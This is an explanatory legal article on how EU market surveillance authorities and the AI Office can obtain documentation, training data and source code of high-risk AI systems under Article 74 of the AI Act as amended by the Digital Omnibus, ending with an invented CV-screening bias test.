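# Access to source code and training data under Article 74 of the EU AI Act

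## Who may demand access, to what, and from when

Article 74 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, governs how public authorities check AI systems on the Union market. Paragraph 12 lets those authorities obtain a high-risk AI system's documentation and the data its developer used to train, validate and test it. Paragraph 13 lets them obtain its source code if two strict conditions are met. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk systems and widening the European Commission's role in supervision.

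### A product safety law

The Act has the same basic design as the Union's laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements, keeps documents that prove the result, attaches a CE mark and can then sell the product in every Member State. Public inspectors mostly check the product after that. In the AI Act, the provider takes the manufacturer's role. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definition of a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A provider outside the Union has the same duties as one inside it. A deployer is anyone who uses the system professionally. The inspector is the market surveillance authority, a national body that can order a system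 corrected or withdrawn.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants. The second is through Annex I, which lists product laws. It covers AI that is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or is itself such a product, if the product law requires an outside assessment. A system with a use listed in Annex III can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement first, and an authority that disagrees has to contest it. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July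 2026.

Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act contains the high-risk requirements:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider identifies foreseeable risks and reduces them throughout the system's life.
- Data (Article 10): the datasets meet quality criteria, and the provider examines them for bias.
- Documentation (Article 11): the provider writes technical documentation from which an authority can assess compliance.
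- Logging (Article 12): the system automatically records events while it runs.
- Transparency (Article 13): deployers receive instructions that let them interpret the output.
- Human oversight (Article 14): people can monitor the system and override or stop it.
- Accuracy and security (Article 15): the system performs consistently and withstands errors and attacks.

For most Annex III uses, no outsider checks the system before it goes on sale. Independent assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, can seek designation only for Annex I products and, within Annex III, biometric systems, according to the list in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider of a CV sorter or a credit-scoring tool therefore assesses its own system before selling it, and the market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to test it.

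An inspector can test a toy by buying one and taking it apart, and can test a hiring tool by submitting invented CVs and comparing the scores. The comparison may well show that women score lower than men with the same record. It will not show whether the provider met the requirement to examine its training data for bias, because that work happens during development, and it may not show what caused the difference in scores. The European Commission gives a similar reason for regulating AI, which is that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision and so cannot easily tell whether it treated a job applicant unfairly.

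Article 74 sets stricter terms for the code than for the papers and data.

| Provision | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Article 74(12) | Documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets | Full access from the provider, where relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its tasks; remote access where appropriate |
| Article 74(13) | Source code | A reasoned request; access must be necessary to assess conformity with the high-risk requirements, and checks based on the data and documentation must be exhausted or insufficient |
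| Article 74(14) | Everything the authority obtains | Confidentiality under Article 78 |

Neither access provision mentions model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine most of its behaviour.

The Digital Omnibus on AI left the wording of paragraphs 12 and 13 unchanged, although industry groups have called for the source code power to be deleted. Its amendments skip from Article 72 to Article 75, and the European Commission's *Article 74*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, has no passage marked as new or amended. However, the Omnibus did change who can use the powers, against which systems and when.

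### National authorities and the AI Office

Each Member State designates its own market surveillance authority, or several of them. In some fields Article 74 assigns the work to a regulator that already supervises the sector:

- Financial supervisors cover systems that banks and other regulated financial institutions sell or use in direct connection with their financial services. A bank's credit-scoring tool qualifies. Its recruitment software probably does not.
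- Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, cover law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems for those purposes.
- Product regulators cover AI in the products they already police, such as medical devices.

Member States can depart from the arrangements for finance and products if they ensure coordination. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the authority for the Union's institutions, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

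Product regulators have Article 74 powers only for products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. For products under Section B, which include aircraft and cars, Article 2(2) excludes most of the AI Act, including Article 74. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so an authority cannot use Article 74 to obtain the training data behind a safety component in an industrial machine. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For Section A products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection and can therefore replace particular AI Act requirements. An authority can ask for source code only to assess compliance with the high-risk requirements, so each requirement replaced would remove a possible reason for asking.

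The larger change gives exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that also supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many different tasks). Under the amended Article 75(1), as the European Commission's *Article 75* sets it out, the first group is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another provider in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group). The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates such platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online services, once they reach 45 million monthly users in the Union.

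Four exceptions keep systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the laws listed in Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2);
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border management authorities or financial institutions provide, in so far as the systems fall under Article 74(6);
- systems for the administration of justice (Annex III, point 8).

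The exception for police, border authorities and banks is badly drafted. Its condition refers to Article 74(6), which deals only with financial institutions, so a strict reading would remove the exception for police and border authorities entirely. The legislature more likely meant the condition to limit only the banks. Recital 31 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* supports that reading, because it holds that responsibility should stay at national level where a sector has its own supervision. All four exceptions apply only to systems that run on the undertaking's own model. A system inside a very large platform stays with the AI Office even if its use appears on the list.

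If a start-up builds a CV sorter on a model it licenses from another company, the national authority supervises it, but the AI Office supervises a CV sorter sold by the model's own developer. For credit scoring, the exception covers systems that financial institutions provide, and a bank that buys a scoring tool from a model developer is only its deployer. As the text reads, the developer then answers to the AI Office and the bank to its financial supervisor. If that supervisor suspects skewed training data, it cannot use Article 74(12) to demand the datasets from the developer, because the article gives access to what providers hold and the provider here answers to the AI Office. The supervisor must instead send the AI Office a reasoned request to take up the matter, and the Office has up to four months to announce whether it will act.

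National authorities also depend on the Office when they investigate a system under their own supervision, such as the start-up's, and cannot obtain information about the underlying model. Once they have made all appropriate efforts, they can ask the Office to enforce access, and the Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. National authorities must in turn assist the Office with inspections on their territory.

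The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Under Article 75a of the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026), these powers expressly include access to documentation, datasets and source code, which the Office may seek by simple request or by binding decision.

Member States have been slow to designate their national authorities. They had until 2 August 2025 to do so and to name a single point of contact, the office through which requests to the AI Office must pass. In March 2026 the Commission's list contained eight contact points for 27 Member States, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By 17 June the Future of Life Institute counted nine Member States that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that appoints and monitors notified bodies. Another twelve had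 legislation pending.

### When the powers start to work

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the start depend on when technical standards became available, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III systems. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, explaining in recital 40 that both the standards and the national authorities were late.

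The postponement leaves paragraphs 12 and 13 in force but with almost no practical effect, because both concern high-risk AI systems and the classification rules in Article 6 do not yet apply. An authority could argue that Annex III already lists systems such as CV sorters, but that would not justify access to source code, because such access must be necessary to assess conformity with requirements that bind nobody before December 2027. The argument is slightly stronger for documentation and datasets, since paragraph 12 refers only to the authority's "tasks", which already include enforcing the Act's bans on certain practices. But a provider could fairly object that its system is not yet classified as high-risk.

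An authority can begin an inspection without winning that argument. Article 74(1) extends the Union's general law on product checks, the Market Surveillance Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, 2019), to every AI system within the Act's scope, whether or not it is high-risk. Article 14(4) of that regulation lets authorities require relevant documents, data and technical information, and access to embedded software where they need it to assess compliance. For example, the Act has banned the use of AI to infer workers' emotions since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes, and an authority that suspects an employer of doing this can already demand the relevant documents. However, the general power does not explicitly cover training datasets or source code, so a provider has more room to dispute what is relevant.

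Systems already on the market may be exempt from access demands for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems from before the new starting dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although the bans apply regardless. Under Recital 39, one unit is enough to exempt every system of the same "type and model". If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a CV sorter in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Read literally, Article 74(12) and (13) do not cover that product either. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, so the Omnibus has extended the exemption to every Annex III system that enters the market in the following 16 months.

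Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Article 111 sets a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components that were in place before 2 August 2027 in the Union's large-scale IT systems, such as its border databases.

Whether the Act applies to an older private hiring or credit tool depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates this with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The definition fits older systems poorly because they never had to undergo such an assessment. A significant change would also be hard to prove. The development records would show whether a provider has redesigned its system or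 merely retrained it on new data, but an authority can demand them under Article 74(12) only once the Act applies. Until then, the authority would have to build its case from outside testing, public information and whatever it can obtain under its general powers.

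## Obtaining documentation and datasets, and what happens on refusal

### What starts an inspection

Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. A rejected job applicant can therefore complain about a CV-sorting system without first proving discrimination. The authority must take the complaint into account but need not open a full investigation.

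Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents under Article 73. The definition in Osborne Clarke's edition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of Union law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully discriminates can therefore cause a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has failed. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers under the AI Office's supervision report to the Office, according to the European Commission's text of the amended Article 75.

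Complaints and reports will miss a lot of discrimination, because an applicant sees only one decision and a provider reports only what it has noticed. Authorities also carry out planned checks, and the Market Surveillance Regulation (EUR-Lex version, 2024) requires them to choose targets by risk, taking into account possible hazards, a company's past record, complaints and media reports. The EU Product Compliance Network's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) gives inspectors common, non-binding guidance across product sectors.

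### The technical documentation

An inspector will usually begin with the technical documentation. Article 11 requires the provider to write it before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date, and Article 18 requires the provider to hold it for ten years after that. Annex IV sets out the contents, which small companies may present in simplified form:

- Design: the system's general logic, what it optimises for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and any pre-trained components from other firms.
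- Data: where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them.
- Testing: the test data, the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory effects, and dated and signed test reports.
- Operation: known limitations, accuracy for particular groups of people, arrangements for human oversight, and changes over the system's life.

If a CV sorter ranks applicants by how closely they resemble people employers hired in the past, the documentation should disclose that objective and the assumptions behind it. An inspector can also look for contradictions, such as a claim that the system is equally accurate for men and women when the results in the test report were not broken down by sex. Under Article 21, the authority can also obtain the system's automatically generated logs if the provider controls them.

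All of this is still the provider's own account of its work, so the authority needs the data to check whether that account is accurate.

### What Article 74(12) gives the authority

Article 74(12) entitles the authority to "full access" to the documentation and the datasets. The Act does not define the phrase, but it naturally means that the authority can see the whole dataset the provider used, not just an extract or a summary. Access does not necessarily include a copy, but paragraph 12 preserves authorities' general powers under the Market Surveillance Regulation, which include copying relevant data. The duty falls on providers. A company that only sold the training data is not an operator under the Act, so the authority has to go through the provider that bought the data.

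Authorities get access only "where relevant", and it must be "limited to what is necessary" for their tasks. *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025), a legal commentary on Article 74, notes that neither the articles nor the recitals explain when access meets these tests. It suggests that the wording may bring in the risk-based approach of product law, under which the scale of the danger determines which powers are appropriate. Bodies that protect fundamental rights are less familiar with that approach.

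The two limits are compatible with "full access" if the authority may open only the necessary datasets but may see each of those in full. On that reading, a complaint about sex discrimination would justify opening all the training, validation and testing data behind a CV sorter, but not the data behind the same company's payroll software. The provider could still argue that a sample would be enough to investigate the complaint. Article 14(2) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which requires authorities to act proportionately, gives that argument some support.

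The authority may also gain access remotely, "where appropriate and subject to security safeguards", through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send queries to another. The data can then stay on the provider's servers while the inspector queries them, which avoids moving very large files and reduces the risk of leaks. However, the provider still controls the environment and may be able to see the inspector's queries. The inspector also has to establish that the data on the server are the data used to train the product. The Act does not specify who chooses between remote access and a copy.

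### What the datasets can show

The Act distinguishes datasets by function. Developers use training data to fit the parameters that the system learns. Validation data help them tune the learning process and notice when a model has fitted its examples too closely to work well on new ones. They use testing data to evaluate the system independently before it goes on sale. If the same CVs appear in the training and testing data, that evaluation is not independent, and the provider's accuracy figures are probably too high.

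Article 10 sets the standards against which the authority judges the data. For a CV sorter, the checks might look like this:

| Subject | What the inspector can do | What might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Compare the files with the recorded sources and the original purpose of collection | CVs from a source that the documentation omits |
| Labelling | Read the labelling instructions and relabel a sample | "Suitable" means only that a past manager hired the person |
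| Representativeness | Compare the people in the data with those the system will assess | Very few applicants over 50 |
| Gaps | Look for missing groups, periods and values | No CVs from a country where the provider sells the tool |
| Bias | Compare labels and errors between groups | Women with the same qualifications have fewer positive labels |

None of these findings would automatically prove an infringement. Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. It also requires the provider to examine the data for possible bias and take appropriate measures against it. An authority will often have a stronger case if the provider never looked for an obvious problem than if it found the problem and only partly fixed it.

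### Missing, licensed and personal data

The datasets may no longer exist. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that critics of the original proposal called dataset access potentially "unworkable" for this reason, and warned that forcing companies to keep data could conflict with data protection law, which requires them to minimise the personal data they hold. The legislature did not resolve the problem, since the documents that Article 18 requires providers to keep for ten years do not include the datasets. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain data, but the general powers of national authorities include no express equivalent. An order would not help if the provider had already deleted the data.

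A confidentiality clause in a data licence is a weak ground for refusal, because a contract with a supplier cannot cancel the provider's statutory duty to give the authority access. However, if the provider had only temporary access to the supplier's data, it may have no copy to show.

Personal data can obstruct an inspection even when the files are complete. A set of CVs may not record ethnicity or disability, so the inspector cannot compare those groups directly. The Act lets providers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the provider must be unable to do this with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and must restrict and document access. It must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A provider might cite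 the ban on sharing to refuse an inspector. That objection looks weak, because Article 74(12) makes no exception for sensitive data. After deletion, however, only the provider's records of its bias tests would remain.

A large dataset is of little use to an authority that lacks the staff and computers to analyse it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governments struggle to supply the expertise and investment that supervision requires. The paper covers systems that act with little human involvement, but a shortage of data scientists would also hamper the inspection of a system that screens CVs.

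### The general inspection powers

An authority that doubts what it has received can turn to Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation. Member States must give their authorities at least the power to:

- demand relevant documents, data and technical information, wherever the company stores them, and access to embedded software where an assessment requires it;
- demand information about supply chains, quantities sold and other models with the same technical characteristics;
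- find out who owns a website connected with the investigation;
- carry out unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks;
- enter business premises, land and vehicles to gather evidence;
- open investigations on their own initiative;
- order a company to correct an infringement or remove a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the product if it does not;
- impose penalties;
- acquire samples, if necessary under a false identity, and inspect and reverse-engineer them, which means working out how they function by taking them apart or probing them;
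- have online content removed or labelled with a warning, or access to it restricted, where nothing else will eliminate a serious risk.

An authority could use its power to ask about similar models to test a provider's claim that a new release is exempt because it belongs to a type that was already on sale before the high-risk requirements applied.

Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets authorities use two of these powers remotely, namely unannounced inspections with physical checks and sampling with reverse engineering. For example, an inspector at the authority's office could open an account with a hiring tool under an assumed name and submit invented CVs. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou think the provision probably allows an authority to act from a different country than the company's, though the Act does not define "remotely". Remote sampling is easy to picture for software that anyone can buy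 online. A remote inspection of a company's internal servers would normally require the company to give access, so it would hardly be unannounced.

### Information that someone else holds

A start-up that builds a CV sorter on another company's general-purpose model will not usually have that model's training data. The authority may then have to send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3), and the Office has 30 days to respond. The authority can make this request only when it is investigating a high-risk system, and it cannot insist on a particular file because the Office decides which information is relevant.

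Article 75(3) also applies the mutual assistance rules of the Market Surveillance Regulation, with the necessary adaptations. Under Article 22 of that regulation, an authority in one Member State can ask its counterpart in another to obtain information from a company there, again within 30 days. The counterpart may refuse if the requesting authority has not shown why the information is necessary, or if the work would substantially impair the counterpart's own activities. The AI Office could presumably refuse on the same grounds.

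The Digital Omnibus on AI gave model developers a further reason to cooperate. Article 25(4) already required a provider and its suppliers of AI components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amended list of fines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* includes breaches of that duty. A provider with a good supply contract may be able to answer some of the authority's questions without involving the AI Office.

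Equality bodies and others that enforce fundamental rights can also obtain information through the market surveillance authority. Article 77 originally let them request documentation on Annex III systems directly. Under the amended version, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows beside the old wording, they ask the authority, which must provide access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or deployer. The amendment extends access from documentation to "information or documentation". It does not mention datasets or source code, so a body that wants raw training data would have to argue that the data count as information. If the documents do not settle whether someone has violated fundamental rights, the body can ask the authority to organise technical testing. The body also keeps any power under other laws to question companies directly,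 as recital 36 of the adopted text of the Omnibus confirms.

### Requests and binding orders

Article 75a(3), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, requires the AI Office to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline, whether it uses a simple request or a binding decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, and the Office must say so in the request, but any answer the company gives must not be incorrect or misleading. If the Office issues a decision, the company must answer completely, and the Office must include in the decision the possible fines and the right to go to court. The Office can use either method even before it formally opens an investigation. Recital 33 bars it from using a related power to circumvent specific limits, so it cannot avoid these formalities by using its general power to demand documents.

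The Office can also inspect a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

National procedures vary because Article 14(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation allows a Member State to let its authority use a power directly, through another public body, or by applying to a court. An authority in one country may therefore be able to order the release of training data itself, while an authority in another needs a judge's approval to make the same demand.

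In all Member States, Article 18 requires any measure, decision or order to state its exact grounds and inform the company of its remedies. The company must normally have at least ten working days to comment beforehand, but an authority can skip this hearing when the matter is urgent. A binding order to produce datasets probably falls under Article 18, which would give a dishonest provider two weeks to alter its files. An authority worried about this would do better to start with an unannounced inspection.

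### What refusal costs

Article 99 of the AI Act covers false answers more clearly than refusals. Under Article 99(5), which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* copies from the July 2026 text, a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure. A provider that sends nothing has not replied. An authority could call that silence an incomplete answer, but courts tend to read penalty provisions narrowly.

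The higher fines in Article 99(4), up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, apply to breaches of listed provisions. The list does not include Article 74 or Article 21, which requires providers to cooperate with authorities. It does include Article 16, which requires a provider to demonstrate on reasoned request that its system meets the high-risk requirements. A provider that refuses to supply anything plainly breaches that duty. A provider that supplies the documentation but withholds the datasets or source code can argue that the documents already demonstrate compliance, and the authority would have to show that they do not.

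National legislation can close this gap, since Article 99(1) leaves Member States to set the rules on penalties and other enforcement measures. The authority may also be able to take the product off the market under Article 83, which lists missing technical documentation, but not missing datasets, as a formal infringement. If the provider does not correct the infringement, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales or have the system withdrawn or recalled. For a company with one main product, that is likely to be a greater threat than a fine.

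The AI Office does not have this difficulty, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* expressly applies the higher fines to companies that disobey its decisions, including decisions demanding datasets or source code. It also applies them to breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)", which suggests that the drafters knew the list was incomplete. The Office can also impose periodic penalties until the company complies. The wording is clumsy, but the ceiling appears to be 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for refusing, plus about €274,000 a day. The specific fine for a false answer would be capped at €20 million, although the Office could argue that a company that lies in reply to a binding decision has also disobeyed it.

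### Which courts review a demand

Providers go to the national courts to challenge a national authority's demand for documents, datasets or source code. Those courts can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the Act, but they have little to guide them so far. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found no such question about the Market Surveillance Regulation, although it had applied since July 2021. National rules also decide whether the provider must comply while the case is pending. In Germany, for example, a challenge normally suspends the order under Section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, unless a statute provides otherwise or the authority orders immediate enforcement. A provider could use the suspension to delay an inspection.

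Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the AI Office's decisions, and a company's case starts in its lower court, the General Court. A simple request is not binding, so there is normally nothing to annul. The safeguards in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75d AI Act Safeguards and further specification* give companies the right to defend themselves and, before the Office finds an infringement, to see its file, on negotiated terms. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine or periodic penalty. Bringing a case does not suspend the decision unless the Court orders a suspension, so a company that withholds its data while it waits for judgment risks increasing penalties.

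## Obtaining source code: the two conditions and what the code can show

An authority that has read the documentation, examined the datasets and tested the system may still not know why the system treats some people worse than others. Article 74(13) then lets it ask for the source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) calls this access a last resort.

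### The two conditions

Under the first condition, access must be necessary to assess whether the system conforms to the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. An authority cannot use paragraph 13 to investigate a banned practice or a provider's quality management, since those rules are outside that section. It would also struggle to use the paragraph against a provider that claims its CV sorter is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Paragraph 13 covers only the code of high-risk systems, so the authority would first have to show from other evidence that the sorter is high-risk.

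The necessity condition also limits how much code the authority can see. If the authority can answer its question by examining the filtering and scoring parts of a hiring tool, it has no ground to ask for the billing software.

The second condition is that tests, audits and checks "based on the data and documentation" from the provider have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". The wording does not make clear whether the authority must also test the system itself or need only work through the provider's material. A careful authority will test the system anyway, because otherwise the provider will name an obvious test that might have settled the matter.

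The word "or" lets the authority stop checking once its checks have proved unable to answer the question, even if it could think of others. A provider also gains little by withholding documents, since thin documentation makes any check based on it insufficient. It can still cause delay by producing new documents each time the authority is about to ask for code. If the provider has a test report from an accredited laboratory, the authority must take due account of it under Article 11(5) of the Market Surveillance Regulation (EUR-Lex version), so a request that ignores a favourable report would be easy to challenge.

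*Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that dataset access under Article 74(12) does not normally let an authority feed new data to a model and observe the response. If the tool is on open sale, the authority can open an account and test it that way. A tool that the provider sells only to large employers, under individual contracts, is harder to obtain. The paper proposes a method that explains a system's decisions from its past outputs alone, which could help here. As such methods improve, however, providers will be able to name more alternatives that an authority should have tried before asking for code.

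The Act prescribes no form for the request, but a sound one lets the provider, and later a court, check both conditions. It states the system and version, the requirement in doubt, the tests performed and their results, what those tests left unresolved, and which parts of the code could resolve it. As with datasets, access need not include a copy, so letting an inspector read the code on the provider's own computer probably counts as access.

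### How the second condition entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained only the first condition. Under its Article 64(2), an authority could see the source code on a reasoned request if this was necessary to assess conformity. The French presidency of the Council added the second condition in May 2022. Its compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), moved the power to Article 63(9). The text's stated aim was to clarify how far authorities should have access to information, particularly source code. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which national ambassadors unanimously sent to ministers that November, kept both conditions and deleted the old Article 64(2).

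Parliament's amendments of June 2023 would have given authorities access to the trained model and its parameters in place of the source code, again only after other means had failed. In the EUR-Lex version, the amendments would also have let authorities exercise all their general powers remotely. Article 74(5) allows this for two of those powers.

For authorities, the final Act follows the Council's wording. The 2021 proposal would also have given notified bodies access to source code, but the final Act gives them access to models and parameters instead. Söderlund suggests that this changed because providers doubted these bodies would keep source code confidential. For authorities, the main change between 2021 and 2024 was an extra condition for access, so a court that looks at the drafting history will find little reason to read paragraph 13 as granting broad access.

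### What counts as source code

The Act does not define source code. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, asks in its *Digital simplification package* (2025) for the power to obtain source code to be deleted. The paper describes source code as the human-readable programming instructions and algorithms that determine how a system works and reaches decisions, and excludes documentation, training datasets, weights and logs. Most of these exclusions do not reduce an authority's access, because other provisions already cover documents, datasets and logs. The exclusion of weights matters a great deal, since the weights may determine most of the ranking in a modern hiring tool.

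Two other sets of rules on access support the industry's reading:

| Who seeks access | What the rules name | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority, Article 74(13) | Source code | Necessary to assess conformity; other checks exhausted or insufficient |
| Notified body, Annex VII, point 4.5 | Training and trained models, including relevant parameters | Necessary to assess conformity; all other reasonable means exhausted and insufficient |
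| Commission, for general-purpose models, Article 92 and its 2026 procedural rules | Source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure and more | Appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation |

The European Commission's *Annex VII*, which reproduces the original wording, shows that the legislature expressly gave notified bodies access to a model's parameters. It could have done the same for authorities in the same Act, but did not. Oddly, a private assessor can therefore examine the weights of a biometric system before it goes on sale, while the public authority that investigates the same system after a complaint has an express right only to its code. Nobody has an express right to the weights of CV-sorting systems, which no notified body checks.

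The Commission's procedural rules for general-purpose models draw the same distinction. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the March draft named source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure separately. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to remove both source code and weights. It saw no added value in access to code and feared that proprietary information would reach competitors. It argued at greater length against access to weights, saying that whoever holds them can retrain the model for other purposes, which an assessment does not require, and that regulators increasingly expect developers to guard them closely. It added that a European demand for weights might encourage governments with weaker legal safeguards to make the same demand. BSA instead proposed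 controlled API access, joint testing or a secure environment in the developer's custody.

The Commission kept both items in the adopted text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which allows access to source code, weights and infrastructure, and to anything the provider's own employees can reach. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). BSA had asked that access be necessary and proportionate, but the regulation requires only that it be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Much of BSA's argument concerns the risk of weights leaving the developer's control, which is smaller if the Commission examines them inside the provider's infrastructure, as the rules permit.

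BSA also objected to letting the Commission make providers switch off logs of its access, because without logs a provider cannot verify how anyone used its code or weights. The adopted version allows this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. National authorities cannot make providers switch off logs when they query a provider's server, although they have the same reason to keep their questions private.

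These rules are good evidence of how the Commission uses the terms, although they apply only to general-purpose models, and a Commission regulation on one article cannot determine what a word means in another. Together with Annex VII, they make it hard to argue that "source code" in Article 74(13) includes weights.

It is less clear whether other material counts as source code. A configuration file that sets a scoring module's pass mark fits DIGITALEUROPE's description reasonably well, because it determines who passes and a person can read it. So does a prompt that tells a language model how to rate CVs, even though it is in ordinary English. The program that trained the model is a harder case, because it shaped the system but may not be part of what the provider sells. An authority that needs any of these should name them in its request instead of relying on the word "code".

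### The general power over embedded software

Article 14(4)(a) of the Market Surveillance Regulation may give authorities a second route to source code. It gives them a general power to obtain embedded software needed for an assessment, without requiring them to try anything else first. If this power covers the source code of high-risk systems, the second condition in Article 74(13) has almost no effect.

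Article 74(13) alone probably governs access to source code when an authority is checking a high-risk system against the high-risk requirements. The Council deliberately added the second condition, which would have achieved nothing if an authority could obtain the same code under an easier test. Under its Article 2(1), the Market Surveillance Regulation does not apply where more specific provisions have the same objective, and Söderlund likewise describes it as the general law beside the AI Act. In the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 74, only paragraph 12 expressly preserves the general powers under that regulation. An authority could argue that Article 74(1) applies the whole regulation to AI systems and that paragraph 13 does not exclude any of it. Gardhouse and colleagues also treat the general powers as additional to the Act's provisions on datasets and code.

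Under the general power, an authority can still ask for the working program instead of its source code, then run it or reverse-engineer it. It may also be able to obtain the weights, as "data" on the technical aspects of a product. The industry's narrow definition of source code puts providers at a disadvantage here, because if weights are not source code, the strict conditions of paragraph 13 do not protect them. The provider must then rely on relevance, proportionality and trade secrecy.

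The other main use of the general rule is to investigate banned practices, because Article 74(13) does not cover them and so cannot displace the rule. Suppose a call centre installs desk cameras that infer workers' emotions. The software inside the cameras is plainly embedded, and the authority needs it to establish what the cameras infer. If the call centre instead sends recordings to an online service, the provider can object that the software is the product itself, not software embedded in one. The authority can answer that Article 74(1) treats every AI system as a product, and that the regulation mentions embedded software only as one example of the technical information it can demand. It is unclear whether access in either case extends to source code. A provider would argue that the legislature mentioned source code in one place and attached conditions to it there. An authority could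 reply that a less restrictive test makes sense for investigating the Act's most serious infringements.

### An invented case

No authority is known to have used Article 74(13). None could yet have met its first condition, because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027.

In January 2028 a start-up begins to sell a CV-screening tool. Its documentation states that equally qualified applicants aged about 35 and about 55 have the same chance of passing. After a complaint, the authority submits 2,000 applications from each age group, with the same skills and recent jobs but different graduation years. Of the younger applicants 600 pass (30%), and of the older 420 (21%). The margin of error for the 9-point gap, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

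1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 2,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 2,000) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The true gap is therefore probably between 6.3 and 11.7 points. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a billion such tests.

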